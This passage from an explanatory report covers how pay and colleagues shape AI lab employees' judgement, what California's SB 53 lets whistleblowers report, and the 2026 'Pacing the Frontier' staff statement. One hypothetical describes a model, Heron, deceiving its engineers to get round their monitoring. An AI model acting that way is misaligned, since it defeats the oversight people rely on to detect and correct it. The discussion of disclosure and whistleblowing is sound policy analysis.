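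Pay may affect her judgement. Employees usually own part of the company, and their compensation often rewards them for staying, at least in the first few years. According to 80,000 Hours, some people stay longer than they think they should. Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in a developer. (The adviser has a connection of its own, which it discloses. A co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.)

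An employee's colleagues also influence her views. 80,000 Hours thinks she is unlikely to reverse them completely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, but it warns that she might take the risks less seriously for social reasons. She might also change her mind because her colleagues have good arguments or she has seen better evidence. Insiders' testimony is hard to interpret because either social influence or good reasons could explain a change of view. Some of Shlegeris's acquaintances changed their views on misalignment after seeing how their company trains its models. The training methods may have been the whole reason, but by then these people also had new colleagues and probably a financial stake, and they might not be able to tell how much each affected them.

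A company can check its employees' judgement by showing the same evidence to people it doesn't pay, as Anthropic did with METR. Employees can also protect their own judgement by keeping friends outside the company and enough savings to quit, as 80,000 Hours recommends.

### What may employees report under SB 53?

Employees can also inform people outside their company. California's SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation when they report to the authorities. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how these protections add to California's older whistleblower law.

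| Who | What she may report with protection | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, or someone in the company who has authority over her or can correct the problem |
| An employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with similar responsibilities who can investigate |
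| A contractor or outside evaluator | Nothing, under these rules | Nobody |

The law calls the people in the second row "covered employees", but it's unclear how many there are. The term could cover only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks, or it could also cover everyone in information security, because the definition of an incident that applies to whistleblowers includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes a loss of property. LawAI expects courts may have to decide.

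Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. This is a serious gap because companies often hire contractors to attack models and evaluate their safety. A contractor who works full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would be taking a risk. The law doesn't protect employees' relatives either, although in the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI.

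Suppose Heron's developer decides that it doesn't have to tell the state about the break-in at another firm. An accountant at the developer sees messages showing that Heron deceived its engineers to get round their monitoring, and that the engineers think a catastrophe is now more likely. She isn't responsible for safety, but she may tell the attorney general that the developer has failed to file a report, because she has reasonable cause to believe it has broken SB 53. An engineer who runs the monitoring could report the danger itself, even if the developer had filed on time. A contractor who found the same messages while testing Heron would have no protection under these rules.

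The engineer's protection depends on the size of the danger, because SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk also applies here. LawAI points out that if she expected 49 deaths, just under the threshold, the rules would not protect her for reporting the danger unless the company had also broken the law. Few people can forecast harm from a new technology that precisely, and she might stay silent because she isn't sure her case qualifies.

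Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director the employee has accused. Boards should therefore hear about problems that managers might prefer to keep from them. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief, so she may be unprotected if she reports an honest suspicion on weak grounds and her name gets out.

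An employee who sues for retaliation has a fairly strong position. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. She can recover legal fees, and a court can intervene before the case ends. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial amount for a company with $500 million in revenue.

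None of these rules gives outside researchers much information. SB 53 lets an employee report to officials and certain colleagues, but it doesn't protect her if she tells a journalist, METR or a university. Officials may also be unable to act on her report. According to LawAI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company hasn't broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

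The rules are more useful for keeping companies honest in what they publish. Outsiders can rarely detect a breach of SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but an employee who knows that a system card breaches it can now report this to the attorney general with legal protection. The company's writers know this, which gives them a reason to be careful.

### What staff can say in public

The non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI used until 2024 barred signers from acknowledging that the agreements existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because she had no complaints or because she had signed one. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but it still lets companies require them to keep training methods secret from other researchers.

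Employees can still say a good deal without revealing secrets. On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but they didn't ask for a pause.

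A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter were anonymous, even though Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed under their own names. Some employees evidently did not want to be identified with even a mild statement that their bosses supported.

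Seventy signatories added comments, and some describe what it's like to work at the companies. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. His colleague Jeremy Hadfield had seen the pace of development pressure companies to cut corners on safety, though he didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that competition was leading all the companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks.

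These comments are evidence about company conduct, which system cards barely cover. None of them names a model, a date or a decision, so readers can't check them or tell which corners anyone cut. The 70 people chose to comment on a statement they agreed with, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. They also disagreed with each other. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good.

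The statement was also less independent than its list of employees might suggest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. The statement may still be sincere, but a company is unlikely to help write something that reveals much it wants to hide. The individual comments are probably better evidence than the shared text.

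Employees have also publicly pressed their companies over a particular decision. In the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff urged their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They could do this without disclosing anything technical.

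Two OpenAI signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" commented on disclosure. Jason Wolfe asked for stronger transparency in the US about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because the public can't make democratic decisions without that information. Brandon Houghton warned that rules that cover only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that independent experts can't examine.

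### Does disclosure depend on people inside?

The requests from Wolfe and Houghton suggest that working inside a company and pushing for disclosure can support each other. OpenAI was able to report that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor only because its staff had designed a test and looked at the results. No law can make a company publish a finding that nobody there made. METR also relied on two Anthropic researchers who collected data for its study and knew what to look for. Without such researchers, a company could comply with every document request and still leave an evaluator confused.

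Disclosure rules can help employees who push for fuller disclosure. A researcher who wants an unflattering result in a system card is more likely to win the argument if she can tell her manager that the law requires a summary and that a misleading one could lead to a lawsuit. LawAI describes the whistleblower provisions as a way of enforcing SB 53's transparency rules. Those provisions can work only if someone inside recognises a false statement and is willing to report it.

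This is a good reason for some safety-minded people, but not all, to work at frontier developers. Outsiders need to read the reports critically, and people who hold shares in the company are poorly placed to do that. The benefit also depends on the role. An employee who tests models or checks risk reports can improve what the public learns, but one who makes a coding product faster may never see the evidence.

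How much an employee can do might also depend on the company. One more careful person could make a bigger difference at a company that has few, though she would also have fewer allies. In 2024, 80,000 Hours advised people who want to reduce catastrophic risks to prefer companies with teams devoted to that work, and said Meta had none. By July 2026, Meta's director of alignment and risk and several colleagues who work on preparedness had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Meta may now be a better place to do such work than that advice suggests, but job titles don't show how much its managers listen to the people who hold them.
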